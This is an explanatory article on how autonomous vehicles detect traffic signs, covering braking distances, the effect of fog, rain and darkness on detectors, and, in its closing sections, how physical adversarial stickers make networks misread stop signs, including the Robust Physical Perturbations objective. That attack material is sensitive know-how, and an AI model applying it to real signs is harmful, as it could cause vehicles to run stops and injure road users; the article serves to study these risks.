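# Traffic sign detection in extreme conditions and the safety of autonomous vehicles

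## How a vehicle reads a traffic sign and acts on it

Traffic sign recognition means finding a traffic sign in camera images and identifying which sign it is. Carmakers sell it as a driver aid, which often shows the speed limit as a small symbol on the dashboard, and developers of driverless vehicles need it so that their software can obey the rules of the road. Both uses rely on neural networks, which work well on a clear day with a clean sign. Fog, rain, darkness, snow on the sign face, faded paint and overhanging branches can make them miss a sign, as can a few stickers or a printed pattern designed to do so. How dangerous a miss is depends on the network and on the rest of the system, from the camera to the brakes.

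### From the camera to the brakes

A forward-facing camera captures images, or frames, often 20 or more a second. Each frame goes to a detector, a neural network that searches the whole image for objects. For each object it finds, the detector outputs a box, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

Detectors come in two main designs. A one-stage detector, such as the widely used YOLO family, produces all its boxes and labels in one pass over the image. A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first picks out regions that might hold an object and then labels each one. One-stage detectors are usually faster but less accurate, according to *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023). Speed is important in a car because a network processing 20 frames a second has only 50 milliseconds per image.

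Engineers then choose a confidence threshold, and the software discards every detection that scores below it. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from NIST, the US standards institute, ran five detectors side by side on simulated approaches to a stop sign. It discarded any single score below 0.20 and required the average of the five to reach 0.75. A threshold that high helps keep a vehicle from braking for signs that do not exist, but it also means the vehicle recognises real ones later. The NIST group chose 0.75 for its own scenario, not as a general safety standard. A score of 0.75 does not mean that the sign is there three times out of four unless the network has been calibrated that way.

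Recall and precision describe the effect of a detector's threshold. Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision is the share of reported signs that are real. Suppose a route has 100 signs and the detector reports 90, of which 80 are real. Recall is 80% and precision is 89%. With a lower threshold, the same detector might report 130 signs, of which 92 are real, raising recall to 92% but reducing precision to 71%. Some engineers prefer the miss ratio, which is 1 minus recall.

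General-purpose detectors can label a stop sign directly because it has a distinctive shape. Most other signs are harder to tell apart, so many systems crop the sign out of the image and pass it to a classifier, a second network used only to identify the sign. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts over a million such crops from around the world into 454 categories. Sign designs and languages differ between countries, which makes networks less accurate outside the countries they were trained on. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a detector trained on roads in 14 European countries was run on recordings from more than 60 countries, its average precision (a score that combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) fell from 0.55 to 0.38.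 The sensors were the same in both sets, so the drop came from the roads and signs.

The software must also decide whether a sign applies to the vehicle, because a vehicle can respond wrongly to a legible sign if the software assigns it to the wrong road. For example, a speed limit beside a frontage road does not apply to traffic on the main carriageway. Lazar and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm tested a rule that counts a sign as relevant if it stands within 5 metres of a lane and inside an area drawn around the lanes. The rule identified 89% of the relevant signs, but only 64% of the signs it marked as relevant were relevant. Their full system adds further checks on content and direction.

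Detections from single frames are unreliable, so software called a tracker links them across frames. It predicts where each box should appear next, matches the prediction to the new detections, and keeps track of the sign through a short gap if the detector misses it. A tracker usually needs several detections before it accepts a sign and a run of misses before it drops one, though the settings vary between systems. On a deliberately hard set of drives, with frequent occlusions and rapid changes of viewpoint, the Qualcomm detector alone had a recall of 0.73 and a precision of 0.66. Adding a tracker built for signs raised these to 0.74 and 0.71. Two standard trackers also raised precision but cut recall to 0.68 and 0.69. Lazar and colleagues attribute the lower recall to the assumption of steady motion across the image, which suits pedestrians and cars better than a sign that barely appears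 to move at a distance and then moves quickly as the vehicle passes it.

A detector's misses tend to come in runs. Fog that hides a sign in one frame hides it in the next, and a pattern designed to defeat the detector stays on the sign for the whole approach. If misses were independent, even a per-frame recall of 0.73 would give only about a two-in-a-million chance of ten misses in a row, and a vehicle gets far more than ten looks at a sign. Much of the disagreement about sign reading is about how long the runs last and where on the approach they fall. Some manufacturers have gone beyond ordinary tracking. Wang, Xie and colleagues found in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that cars on sale commonly keep a detected sign in memory until they have finished responding to it.

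Many vehicles also carry a stored map of lanes, stop lines and signs. In some designs, the map is more than a backup for the camera. Autoware is an open-source driving system, and its guide for map makers, *Stop line*, instructs them to draw a stop line on the map and link it to a stop sign and to the lane that must obey it. The software module that handles stop lines uses only those linked to a stop sign. A vehicle built this way will stop at a mapped sign that its camera has missed, but the module will not respond to a sign missing from the map, however well the camera reads it.

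That makes the age of the map important. Vassilev and colleagues argue that a vehicle still needs to see signs for itself because stop signs also go up at roadworks and swing out from the sides of school buses. They add that even with a correct map, a vehicle can misplace a sign if it is slightly wrong about its own position. Cameras and maps can also supply information to each other. Zhao and colleagues added the signs they recognised on a test drive to a map. *Driving by the Rules* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of more than 10,000 video clips for the task of extracting the rule from a sign and matching it to the right lane.

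These steps produce a short list of signs, such as a stop sign at a given location that applies to the vehicle's lane. The planner turns this list into a driving decision. *Class Architecture and Overview*, a document for Apollo, the open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu, describes a planner that looks up the stored map and has separate components for traffic rules, path and speed. Autoware's planner calculates a speed that brings the vehicle to rest just before the stop line, then lets it set off again. The control system then compares the planned speed with the actual speed many times a second and adjusts the throttle and brakes to reduce the difference.

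### Who has to obey the sign

The same camera and networks can be used for driver assistance or driverless operation. In driver assistance, a person drives, and the software shows the sign, gives a warning, or at most handles part of the driving under supervision. In driverless operation, nobody supervises from the driver's seat, so the software itself has to obey the sign.

Intelligent speed assistance is the clearest example of driver assistance. The European Commission describes it as a system that prompts drivers to slow down when they exceed the limit and leaves them in full control of their speed. Under the rules of the European Union (2023), it can use a warning sound, a vibration, pressure through the controls or automatic speed control. Better systems take the limit from a map as well as from the camera, according to the European Transport Safety Council's notice *New legislation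 will boost availability of digital speed limit information*. If the system misses a sign, it shows the driver an old limit or none, and the warning fails to sound or sounds at the wrong speed. The driver loses a reminder but can still look for the sign by the road.

Assistance that brakes for stop signs is closer to automated driving than speed assistance is. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the Model S manual, says the feature relies mainly on the cameras, is more accurate when the map is up to date, and should never be depended on to decide when to stop. In principle, a missed sign is no more serious here than in speed assistance. In practice, the driver has to notice in time to react that the car is not slowing down, and a driver who has watched it stop correctly many times may be slow to notice.

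A driverless vehicle has no driver to notice a sign that the system misses. If the camera misses a stop sign and the map does not contain it, the vehicle has no data indicating that it should stop at the line, although it may still brake for crossing traffic that its other sensors detect. If it misses a speed limit sign, it may keep driving too fast. False detections are also dangerous, because a vehicle that brakes hard for a sign that isn't there risks being hit from behind.

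### Reading distance and braking distance

A vehicle that must stop for a sign has to recognise it in time to brake. Its reading distance is how far from the sign it is when it first recognises the sign reliably. Its braking distance is how far it travels between starting to brake and standing still. The reading distance must exceed the braking distance by at least the distance the vehicle travels while the system reacts.

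Reading distance depends heavily on how large the sign appears in the image, and simple geometry gives that. Light from the two edges of the sign passes through the lens and lands on the sensor, forming two similar triangles, one outside the camera and one inside. The sign's width L relates to its distance D as the width of its image s relates to the focal length f:

$$\frac{L}{D} = \frac{s}{f}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{fL}{D}$$

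If the focal length is in pixels, s is too. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a stop sign 0.75 m wide at a distance of 50 m is 2,000 × 0.75 / 50 = 30 pixels wide in the image. At 100 m it is 15 pixels wide, and at 200 m fewer than 8, which roughly agrees with the 10 by 10 pixels that Lazar and colleagues give for signs at 200 m. Their detector had an average precision of 0.90 on signs larger than 96 by 96 pixels, but only 0.51 on signs smaller than 32 by 32. A longer lens enlarges the sign in the image but narrows the field of view.

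The formula also explains why a sign's image grows faster as the vehicle gets closer. The image grows by less than 2 pixels between 100 m and 90 m, but doubles from 75 to 150 pixels between 20 m and 10 m. Most frames of an approach therefore show a small sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that, for a vehicle at constant speed, the number of frames at a given image size is inversely proportional to the square of that size. At 35 mph and 20 frames a second, a camera with the focal length above takes about 64 frames while the sign grows from 15 to 30 pixels, and about 32 while it grows from 30 to 60.

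Braking distance follows from speed and deceleration. A vehicle that slows at a constant rate a from speed v takes a time v/a to stop, and its average speed over that time is v/2. Multiplying the two gives

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A vehicle travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) needs about 20 m to stop if it brakes hard, at 6 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², the gentler rate that road engineers use, it needs 36 m. The Texas Department of Transportation's *4.11.1 Stopping Sight Distance* notes that about 90% of drivers brake harder than this, and that at this rate they can still steer on a wet surface. On a slippery road that allows only 2 m/s², the vehicle needs 61 m.

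On level ground, friction limits a vehicle's deceleration to the coefficient of friction between tyre and road times the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) gives coefficients of 0.7 to 0.8 for dry asphalt, 0.4 to 0.5 for wet asphalt, 0.2 to 0.3 for packed snow and 0.1 to 0.2 for ice. The simulated drives in *VLM-CASE* (2026) use 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 for dry, wet and snowy roads. A deceleration limit of 2 m/s² therefore corresponds to packed snow or the least slippery ice, while wet asphalt allows about 4 to 5 m/s².

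Even so, the formula is optimistic, because it assumes that the tyres keep their full grip throughout. In *OSC2Runner* (2026), a simulated car braked from 80 km/h on wet asphalt. The formula predicted 70.5 m, but the car needed 125.4 m in the detailed physics engine, which allows for tyre slip and water under the tyres. This is only one simulated manoeuvre, and the size of the gap surely depends on the tyre model, but underestimating the distance is the more dangerous kind of error.

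The distance a vehicle travels during the reaction time adds to its braking distance. For human drivers, Texas uses a cautious design value of 2.5 seconds, which is 39 m at 35 mph and more than the braking distance itself. FHWA, the US federal highway agency, puts normal reaction times at about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. For automated vehicles tested in California, Vassilev and colleagues cite averages between 0.82 and 0.93 seconds. The table below assumes 0.9 seconds, or 14 m at 35 mph. It also shows how wide the stop sign would appear to the example camera at the last moment when a full stop is still possible.

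| Braking at 35 mph | Braking distance | With 0.9 s reaction | Width of the sign at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, dry road (6 m/s²) | 20 m | 34 m | 44 pixels |
| Moderate (3.4 m/s²) | 36 m | 50 m | 30 pixels |
| Slippery road (2 m/s²) | 61 m | 75 m | 20 pixels |

So on a slippery road the detector has to recognise a sign when it appears less than half as wide in the image as it would for a hard stop on a dry road. Bad weather also makes such small signs harder to read. If the detector needs a sign to be 20 pixels wide in clear air, it can read the sign from 75 m, which is barely enough for the worst case in the table. If falling snow blurs the image so that the detector needs 40 pixels, that distance shrinks to about 37 m. Even if the vehicle braked as soon as it could, it would cross the stop line at more than 27 mph.

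Simulations at NIST give a first idea of how much weather shortens the distance at which a vehicle can read a sign. The vehicle approached a stop sign at 30 mph, with a calculated stopping distance (including reaction) of about 26 m on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet. The wet figure assumes a friction coefficient of 0.25, which is closer to packed snow than to rain; a coefficient of 0.45 would give about 34 m. Thicker fog lowered the detectors' confidence throughout, and fog combined with darkness was the most harmful weather tested. In one run with cloud, rain, fog and darkness together, and an ambulance partly hiding the sign, average confidence passed 0.75 only at 11 to 12 m. With the same obstruction in clear daylight, it passed 0.75 at about 13.5 m, so in this pair of runs the parked ambulance caused most of the loss in reading distance and the weather accounted for about two metres.

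Slowing down helps because braking distance grows with the square of speed. On the slippery road, slowing from 35 to 25 mph cuts a vehicle's braking distance from 61 m to 31 m. With reaction time included, the vehicle needs about 41 m to stop from the lower speed. A cautious human driver slows down without thinking about it, but a driverless vehicle does so only if its developers have built in a rule that ties speed to how far the vehicle can see and how well its tyres grip.

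### Three views of the danger

Researchers and engineers disagree about which failures are most worrying. Some worry most about ordinary bad conditions, because rain, fog, darkness and worn signs affect every vehicle on the road without anyone intending harm, and bad weather can act on both distances at once. Others see a serious security hole in altered signs, which are real or printed signs that someone has changed on purpose so that a network misreads or misses them. An attacker can pick the junction, and the same alteration may work on every passing vehicle that runs a vulnerable network. A third group holds that a complete vehicle is much harder to fool than its sign detector, because the vehicle runs the stop line only if the missed detection outlasts the tracker and the stored map also lacks the sign.

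## The view that weather, darkness and worn signs are the main danger

People who worry most about ordinary bad conditions first point out how common they are. An altered sign can mislead the vehicles that pass it, but a foggy morning affects every vehicle in a city at every sign, and vehicles that use the same neural network are likely to fail at the same signs.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet passes 100,000 signs in a morning and fog raises its miss rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The fog causes 90 extra misses. An attacker who hides one stop sign from the ten fleet vehicles that pass it causes ten misses. A second camera on each vehicle would do little about the fog, which would obscure its view too. Operators can slow or park the fleet when bad weather is forecast, but they get no such warning of a sticker on a sign.

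The argument therefore depends on how badly these conditions degrade sign reading. For some years, results on the best-known test suggested that computers had little trouble reading signs.

### Better than people at daytime photographs

That test was the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public competition that reached its final in 2011. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe how they built it. They recorded about ten hours of driving in Germany, all in daylight, and cut out 51,840 images of single signs in 43 types. Competing software had to name the sign in each of 12,630 test images. Thirty-two people each named the signs in a share of the same images, and then one person, the best of eight in a trial, named the signs in all of them.

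The winning entry averaged the answers of several convolutional neural networks and got 99.46% right, with about 68 errors. The best person scored 99.22% (about 99 errors) and the average person 98.84% (about 147). Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, wrote that their method "outperforms humans by a factor of two". That is true for the average person, but the best person made only about 1.4 times as many errors as the winning entry. A later entry on the competition's leaderboard, GTSRB's *Results*, scored 99.71%, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

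The test left out most of what makes sign reading hard on the road. A person had already found and cropped every sign, so the software never had to search a whole street scene. The images included no night driving. The organisers also dropped any sign type with fewer than nine examples, and they shuffled the test images so software could not follow a sign from frame to frame.

More than 15% of the committee's few remaining errors came from a single priority-road sign, a yellow diamond, in frames so overexposed that the yellow had mostly vanished. Reflections and graffiti caused a few more. People read all of these signs easily. Zhao and colleagues caution that high benchmark accuracy may not carry over to real roads, and the physics of image formation explains much of the gap.

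### How each condition damages the image

Fog scatters light out of the path between sign and camera and scatters daylight into it. The usual description is the Koschmieder model, which researchers also use to paint artificial fog onto clear photographs, as *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. If a point on the sign has brightness J in clear air, the fog itself has brightness A, and β measures how dense the fog is, then the camera at distance D records

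$$I = J e^{-\beta D} + A\left(1 - e^{-\beta D}\right)$$

Take the white letters and the red background of a stop sign, with brightnesses J₁ and J₂. The fog adds the same amount to both, so that term cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$I_1 - I_2 = (J_1 - J_2)\, e^{-\beta D}$$

Contrast therefore falls exponentially with distance. In fog where 5% of the contrast survives at 100 m, β is about 0.03 per metre. In that fog, 36% of the contrast remains at 34 m, the distance needed for a hard stop from 35 mph in the earlier example. 22% remains at 50 m, and 11% at 75 m, the distance needed on a slippery road.

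Under this law, a better detector increases the reading distance only modestly. A detector that needs 20% of the original contrast can read the sign from 54 m in this fog, and one that needs only 10% can read it from 77 m. If the fog becomes twice as dense, both distances halve. The first detector can then read the sign only from 27 m, which is too late even for the hard stop.

Rain degrades camera images in several ways at once. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) filmed night driving in the rain in India, and in *Beyond Benchmarks* they list droplets on the lens, bright reflections from the wet road and lower contrast. Falling drops also leave streaks, because each drop moves a few centimetres while the shutter is open. Snowflakes are larger and opaque, and falling snow whitens the whole scene.

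Less light reaches the camera in the dark, which makes the image noisier. Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reach a pixel varies at random by about the square root of the average. If a pixel collects an average of 10,000 photons by day, the count varies by about 100, or 1%. If it collects 100 at night, the count varies by about 10, or 10%, and the noise hides fine detail. The camera can amplify the signal, which also amplifies the noise, or keep the shutter open longer.

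A longer exposure causes motion blur. When a vehicle drives straight at speed v towards a sign a distance D ahead and X to one side, the sign's image moves across the sensor at fXv/D², where f is the focal length in pixels. With the 2,000-pixel lens used earlier, a sign 4 m to the side and a speed of 35 mph, the image moves about 1.5 pixels during a 30-millisecond exposure at 50 m and 37 pixels at 10 m. Forward motion therefore blurs near signs most, and Stallkamp and colleagues found blurred and doubled images among their closest signs. Distant signs matter more for braking, and they blur mainly when the vehicle turns. At a turn rate of 10 degrees a second, the whole image shifts by about 10 pixels during the same exposure, a third of the width of a stop sign at 50 m.

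Headlights create the opposite problem. Sign faces are retroreflective, meaning they send light back towards its source, so a nearby sign can shine so brightly that its pixels reach their maximum value. The letters and background then both appear white, and no later processing can separate them. Low sun and oncoming headlights can do the same to a large part of the picture. Esfahani (2021), in *Robust Glare Detection*, notes that glare also comes off reflective surfaces and varies between cameras because it depends on shutter speed and exposure.

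A spot of dirt on the camera lens hides a sign for only part of the approach, because the spot stays fixed while the sign's image moves outwards as the vehicle gets nearer. A film of road grime, however, lowers contrast across the whole image for the rest of the drive.

Driving closer may not help when the sign itself is worn or covered. A vehicle in fog will eventually read a clean sign, though perhaps too late, but a sign covered in snow can be as illegible at 5 m as at 50 m. Fading removes a sign's colour but leaves its outline. A branch may hide a sign from one lane but not the next.

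### CURE-TSD and its twelve conditions

Measuring these effects one at a time requires footage of the same street with and without each one, which is nearly impossible to get by filming. Temel, Alshawi and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection*, used visual-effects software instead. Their dataset, CURE-TSD, has 5,733 videos of 300 frames each (about 1.72 million frames), with labels for 14 types of sign.

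The videos come from 98 clean clips, 49 filmed in Belgium and 49 rendered in a game engine. The team added 12 conditions to the filmed clips and 11 to the rendered ones, because the game engine has no haze, each at five strengths. The dataset's own page, OLIVES Lab's *CURE-TSD*, counts 49 × 12 × 5 + 49 = 2,989 real videos and 49 × 11 × 5 + 49 = 2,744 rendered ones. The team judged the strengths by eye. Level 1 makes no difference to a human viewer, and level 5 makes small and distant signs nearly impossible to see.

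*Traffic Signs in the Wild* (2018), the organisers' report, describes the Video and Image Processing Cup of 2017, a student competition based on the dataset. Nineteen teams took part, and they could not use the test videos while developing their software. The winning team, Neurons, trained a network to identify the condition, then corrected the contrast or removed the rain accordingly before searching for signs. It reached a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.32, so it missed about two signs in three. The next three teams had recalls between 0.25 and 0.28. The scores were this low partly because fewer than 2% of the test videos were clean. Under severe conditions, the four teams' precision fell by an average of 0.17 and their recall by 0.28.

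Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019), in *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, then evaluated the two best entries on the real videos alone. Averaged over the two, precision fell from 0.50 on clean video to 0.36 on degraded video, a loss of 29%, and recall fell from 0.18 to 0.06, a loss of 68%. They describe these as the losses under severe conditions, but their figures for level 5 alone are lower, at 20% for precision and 65% for recall.

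| Condition added to the video | Loss of precision | Loss of recall |
|---|---|---|
| Codec error (faulty video compression) | 79% | 93% |
| Overexposure | 71% | 92% |
| Rain | 55% | 87% |
| Loss of colour | 32% | 82% |
| Haze | 11% | 79% |
| Snow | 11% | 72% |
| Dirty lens | 28% | 71% |
| Gaussian blur (even in all directions) | 18% | 70% |
| Noise | 1% | 62% |
| Lens blur | 12% | 45% |
| Darkening | 19% | 41% |
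| Shadow | 8% | 21% |

Recall falls more than precision in every row. Degraded images mainly cause these detectors to miss signs and, to a lesser extent, to report signs that are not there.

The averages combine two algorithms that performed very differently. The better one lost 80% of its recall, which fell from 0.29 to 0.06. The other lost 22%, but it had found only 7% of the signs on clean video, so its recall had little room to fall. Haze eliminated all of the first algorithm's recall and 2% of the second's. Loss of colour also eliminated all of the first's recall, evidently because it depended on colour, and reduced the second's by 10%. Only codec error and overexposure reduced the recall of both by more than half. Codec error moves pieces of the picture around, and part of the measured loss comes from the scoring, which counts a sign recognised in the wrong place as a miss. The overexposure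 result is more relevant to driving, because overexposure erases detail as headlights and low sun do.

An earlier test on cropped signs supports the same conclusion. In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) trained simple classifiers on 7,292 clean crops and tested them on about 200,000 degraded ones. Every method lost at least 27% of its accuracy under severe blur or severe overexposure, and at least 46% under severe codec error. Darkening reduced accuracy by a few per cent at most, because the software rescales each image's brightness before classifying it. The team concluded that conditions that destroy or displace the sign's structure are the worst.

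The 2019 study of the real videos also tested whether the image alone could predict the losses. The researchers subtracted the clean version of each frame from the degraded one, leaving only the change. They then applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a picture down into striped patterns from coarse to fine, and took the logarithm of each pattern's strength. Every condition left a recognisable signature. Rain, for instance, produced a horizontal band, because its vertical streaks repeat from left to right. Within each condition, detection was worse when the average signal was stronger, with a rank correlation of 0.85 for recall and 0.64 for precision (1 would be a perfect match in order).

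The correlation makes this finding look stronger than it is. Both quantities change as the researchers increase the effect, so some agreement in rank is almost inevitable. Darkening and overexposure have nearly identical signatures, yet one reduced recall by 41% and the other by 92%. The method also needs a clean picture of the same scene. Temel and colleagues accept that this suits a fixed roadside camera, and that a moving vehicle would need a version that works without a clean picture.

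These scores are all out of date. A detector that finds 18% of signs in clear footage is far worse than what engineers would use in 2026, and the percentages are a better guide to which kinds of damage are worst than to how often a present-day vehicle misses a sign.

### Night and weather tests since 2025

Newer detectors still fail badly in conditions that their training did not cover. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (Mishra and Lone, 2025) presents INTSD, a dataset with real night-time images from six districts of India. It has 11,016 images, about 10,000 of them taken at night, with 14,044 labelled signs and other boards in 41 classes. The images cover lit and unlit roads in clear and rainy weather, and the cameras range from cheap action cameras to smartphones.

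The main experiment used YOLO-TS, a recent traffic sign detector, and the eight sign classes that INTSD shares with an existing Indian daytime dataset. All tests used night images. The score is mAP@50, the average precision averaged over all classes, where a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. YOLO-TS scored 5.3% when trained on daytime images only, 91.8% when trained on equal numbers of day and night images, and 92.1% when trained on night images only. Mishra and Lone's own detector scored 5.9%, 94.3% and 93.8% with the same three training sets.

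Finding the signs, the step that the German benchmark skipped, was much harder than identifying them. The daytime-trained YOLO-TS still identified 72% of signs correctly when the researchers had already cropped them.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The day and night images came from different collections, so differences in cameras and framing, as well as darkness, may have contributed to the collapse in performance. Also, the same physical sign can appear in several INTSD images. The researchers divided the images to balance the classes, and if views of one sign ended up in both the training and the test data, the scores above 90% overstate how well the detectors perform.

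The selection of images also inflates the scores. Mishra and Lone took one frame a second from their videos and threw out frames in which glare or blur made every sign unreadable. Mishra, Tailor and Lone later went back to the source videos and tested three detectors on every frame. Scores fell from 90–94% on the selected images to 60–70%. A vehicle cannot discard bad frames, but it can combine them with better ones, which a single-image test does not allow.

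Recent evidence on sign detection is thinner for rain and snow. *Traffic Sign Detection Related to Weather Variations* (2026) reports tests of the YOLOv8 detector on real video with simulated rain and snow. Accuracy fell markedly in both, and snow caused further problems by covering parts of the scene, lowering contrast and changing how surfaces reflect light. Signs with bold shapes and high contrast held up better than those with fine detail, so stop signs should be easier to recognize in such weather than speed limit signs, which depend on their digits.

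The evidence is weakest for worn signs. *Traffic Sign Detection and Quality Assessment Using YOLOv8*, a study of day and night driving, links detection rates to sharpness, brightness and contrast, and recommends better sign materials and regular maintenance. INTSD has a class for signs that are broken, rusted, vandalised or covered with leaflets. A network trained on that class learns to detect damaged signs, which is useful to a road authority, but the vehicle still cannot identify whether a damaged sign was a stop sign.

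### The objection that the weather is simulated

Much of the evidence for this view comes from artificial weather, which may not resemble real weather. The haze in CURE-TSD is a grey ellipse that the team placed by hand over the farthest point of the road, with some blur and a change of contrast. It does not follow the exponential law, because the software has no data on how far away each object is. The shadows are regular vertical stripes. Each video has only one condition, whereas a winter evening can bring darkness, snow and a dirty lens together. Because the team set the strengths by eye, nobody can say what rainfall or visibility level 5 corresponds to, or how often drivers meet it.

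Other driving research has the same problem. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that the foggy and rainy versions of Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes, are also synthetic. Real collections exist but are often small. Foggy Driving, which *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* lists, has 101 images.

In reply, Temel, Alshawi and colleagues compared detection scores in the Belgian footage with scores in the game-engine footage for each condition. The two sets of scores tended to rise and fall together, with rank correlations that averaged 0.92 for recall and 0.78 for precision. They conclude that tests in a simulator can predict robustness in similar real scenes. But the same visual-effects software had added the same rain and blur to both sets of footage. The agreement is evidence that rendered streets can stand in for filmed ones, but the comparison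 did not test whether simulated rain affects detection in the same way as real rain.

A better reply comes from unsimulated footage. *GLARE* (2022) presents 2,157 American dashcam images of signs in strong sun glare. Standard detectors that did well in ordinary light averaged 19.4 out of 100 on these images, by a stricter version of the score used for INTSD. Training on glare images raised the average to 42.3, which is still poor. INTSD also contains real darkness, headlights and blur.

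These real images also suggest that simulation can make a condition look too easy. CURE-TSD simulates darkness by lowering the brightness of daytime images, which software can largely reverse, and one of the two competition algorithms lost no recall to this effect. Real night adds photon noise, longer exposures and headlight glare, and YOLO-TS, trained on daytime images, detected almost no signs in those conditions. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different networks and roads, but it undercuts the assumption that simulated weather must exaggerate the danger.

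The same real footage also weakens the case for this view. If a few thousand night images can raise a detector's score from 5% to above 90%, then much of the danger at night comes from gaps in the training data, which developers can fill. Night footage is easy to collect, but dense fog, heavy snowfall and signs crusted with ice are rarer and harder to film, and the public evidence on sign detection in these conditions is still mostly simulated. A detector's score on single images also does not establish how often a vehicle misses a sign. Lazar and colleagues report that their complete system missed fewer than 1% of signs in clear weather, rain, snow and fog alike.

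## The view that altered stop signs are a serious security hole

A system that misses fewer than 1% of signs on average can still miss a particular sign almost every time if somebody has altered it to avoid detection, and this is what security researchers worry about. Ordinary miss rates are measured on signs that nobody has tampered with, so they don't show what an attacker could do.

Researchers call such a sign a physical adversarial example. In older, digital attacks, the attacker edits an image before the network receives it, which in a car would require breaking into the camera or the computer. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) assumes a weaker attacker, who cannot touch the vehicle's systems but can change the objects the vehicle relies on. Stop signs stand on public streets, and a printed sticker costs little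 and works as long as it stays up.

A vandal can already cause harm by sawing down a stop sign, but a missing sign endangers human drivers too, and somebody soon reports it. People can still read a sign altered with stickers, so they have less reason to report it. Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers to resemble graffiti, which is so common on road signs that they expected the stickers to "hide in the human psyche".

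Altered signs are less well disguised than their designers hoped. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) asked 37 people to rate how natural signs looked in pictures, on a five-point scale where lower scores meant more natural. Untouched signs averaged 1.8, while signs with the stickers and posters of 2017 and 2018 scored 3.7 or more. But people who think a sign looks odd do not necessarily report it, and the survey did not measure how long a real sticker would stay up.

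### Why a small change can move a network's output

A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest. Near any given image, the scores respond to small changes in the pixels roughly in proportion. Take the margin by which "stop" beats "speed limit". If the margin reacts to pixel value i with strength wᵢ, and the attacker changes that value by δᵢ, the margin changes by

$$\Delta = \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i$$

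If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving each one by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. The margin then falls by ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|.

A crop 32 pixels square holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 1. If every wᵢ is 0.05 in size and the attacker changes each value by 0.02, which a person would hardly notice, the margin falls by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.02, or about 3.1. In most classifiers the margin is the logarithm of the odds, so the odds in favour of "stop" fall by a factor of about 22, which reduces a probability of 90% to 29%.

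Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because its contributions mostly cancel out. The typical change in the margin is 0.05 × 0.02 × √3,072, or about 0.06, which alters the odds by 6%. A network can therefore classify a grainy image correctly and still fail on one that was altered to mislead it.

A sticker covers only part of the sign but can change that part greatly. In this simple model, changing a tenth of the values by 0.2 has the same effect as changing all of them by 0.02. The larger change is visible, but a physical attack must use visible changes anyway, because a camera cannot pick up changes that are too faint.

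The attacker finds the wᵢ with backpropagation, the calculation developers use to train networks, but applies it to the pixels instead of the network's internal weights. The fast gradient sign method, which *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) calls foundational, takes a single step in the resulting direction. Stronger methods take many small steps and recalculate the direction after each one. All of these methods need full knowledge of the network, which makes them white-box attacks.

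The proportional model explains how the effects add up, but not why training leaves networks so sensitive. Ji, Hu and colleagues write in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted.

Networks and people may rely on different features to recognize stop signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make stop signs with one feature missing, and showed them to a detector and to 100 people. Without the lettering, only 19% of people's answers were "stop sign", but the detector still reported one in 82% of images. Without the usual shape, 35% of people's answers were "stop sign", and the detector reported one in 62% of images. The detector evidently depended more on shape than on the word STOP, so it can report a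 stop sign in a picture that a pedestrian would take for street art.

### Robust Physical Perturbations

A pattern that fools a network in one photograph usually fails in the next, when the camera has moved and the light has changed. In 2017 Eykholt and colleagues published a method for finding patterns that keep working, called Robust Physical Perturbations. It searches for the change δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

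$$\lambda\,\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\; y^*\big)$$

Here f is the network, θ is its internal weights, and y* is the label the attacker wants, such as "speed limit 45". The loss J measures how far the network's output is from that label. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to y*, which is 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.2 when it is 80%. Reducing J therefore moves the network's output closer to the wrong label.

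The mask M confines the change to the sign. It is a grid of zeros and ones the size of the image, and multiplying the change by it removes the change wherever the grid has a zero. Digital attacks often alter the background as well, but an attacker in the street cannot control what is behind a sign, and the background shifts as the vehicle moves. The attacker can also use the mask to make the result look like graffiti.

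The first term penalises large changes. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the total size of the change, and λ sets the weight given to size relative to effectiveness. A higher λ gives a subtler pattern that works less often.

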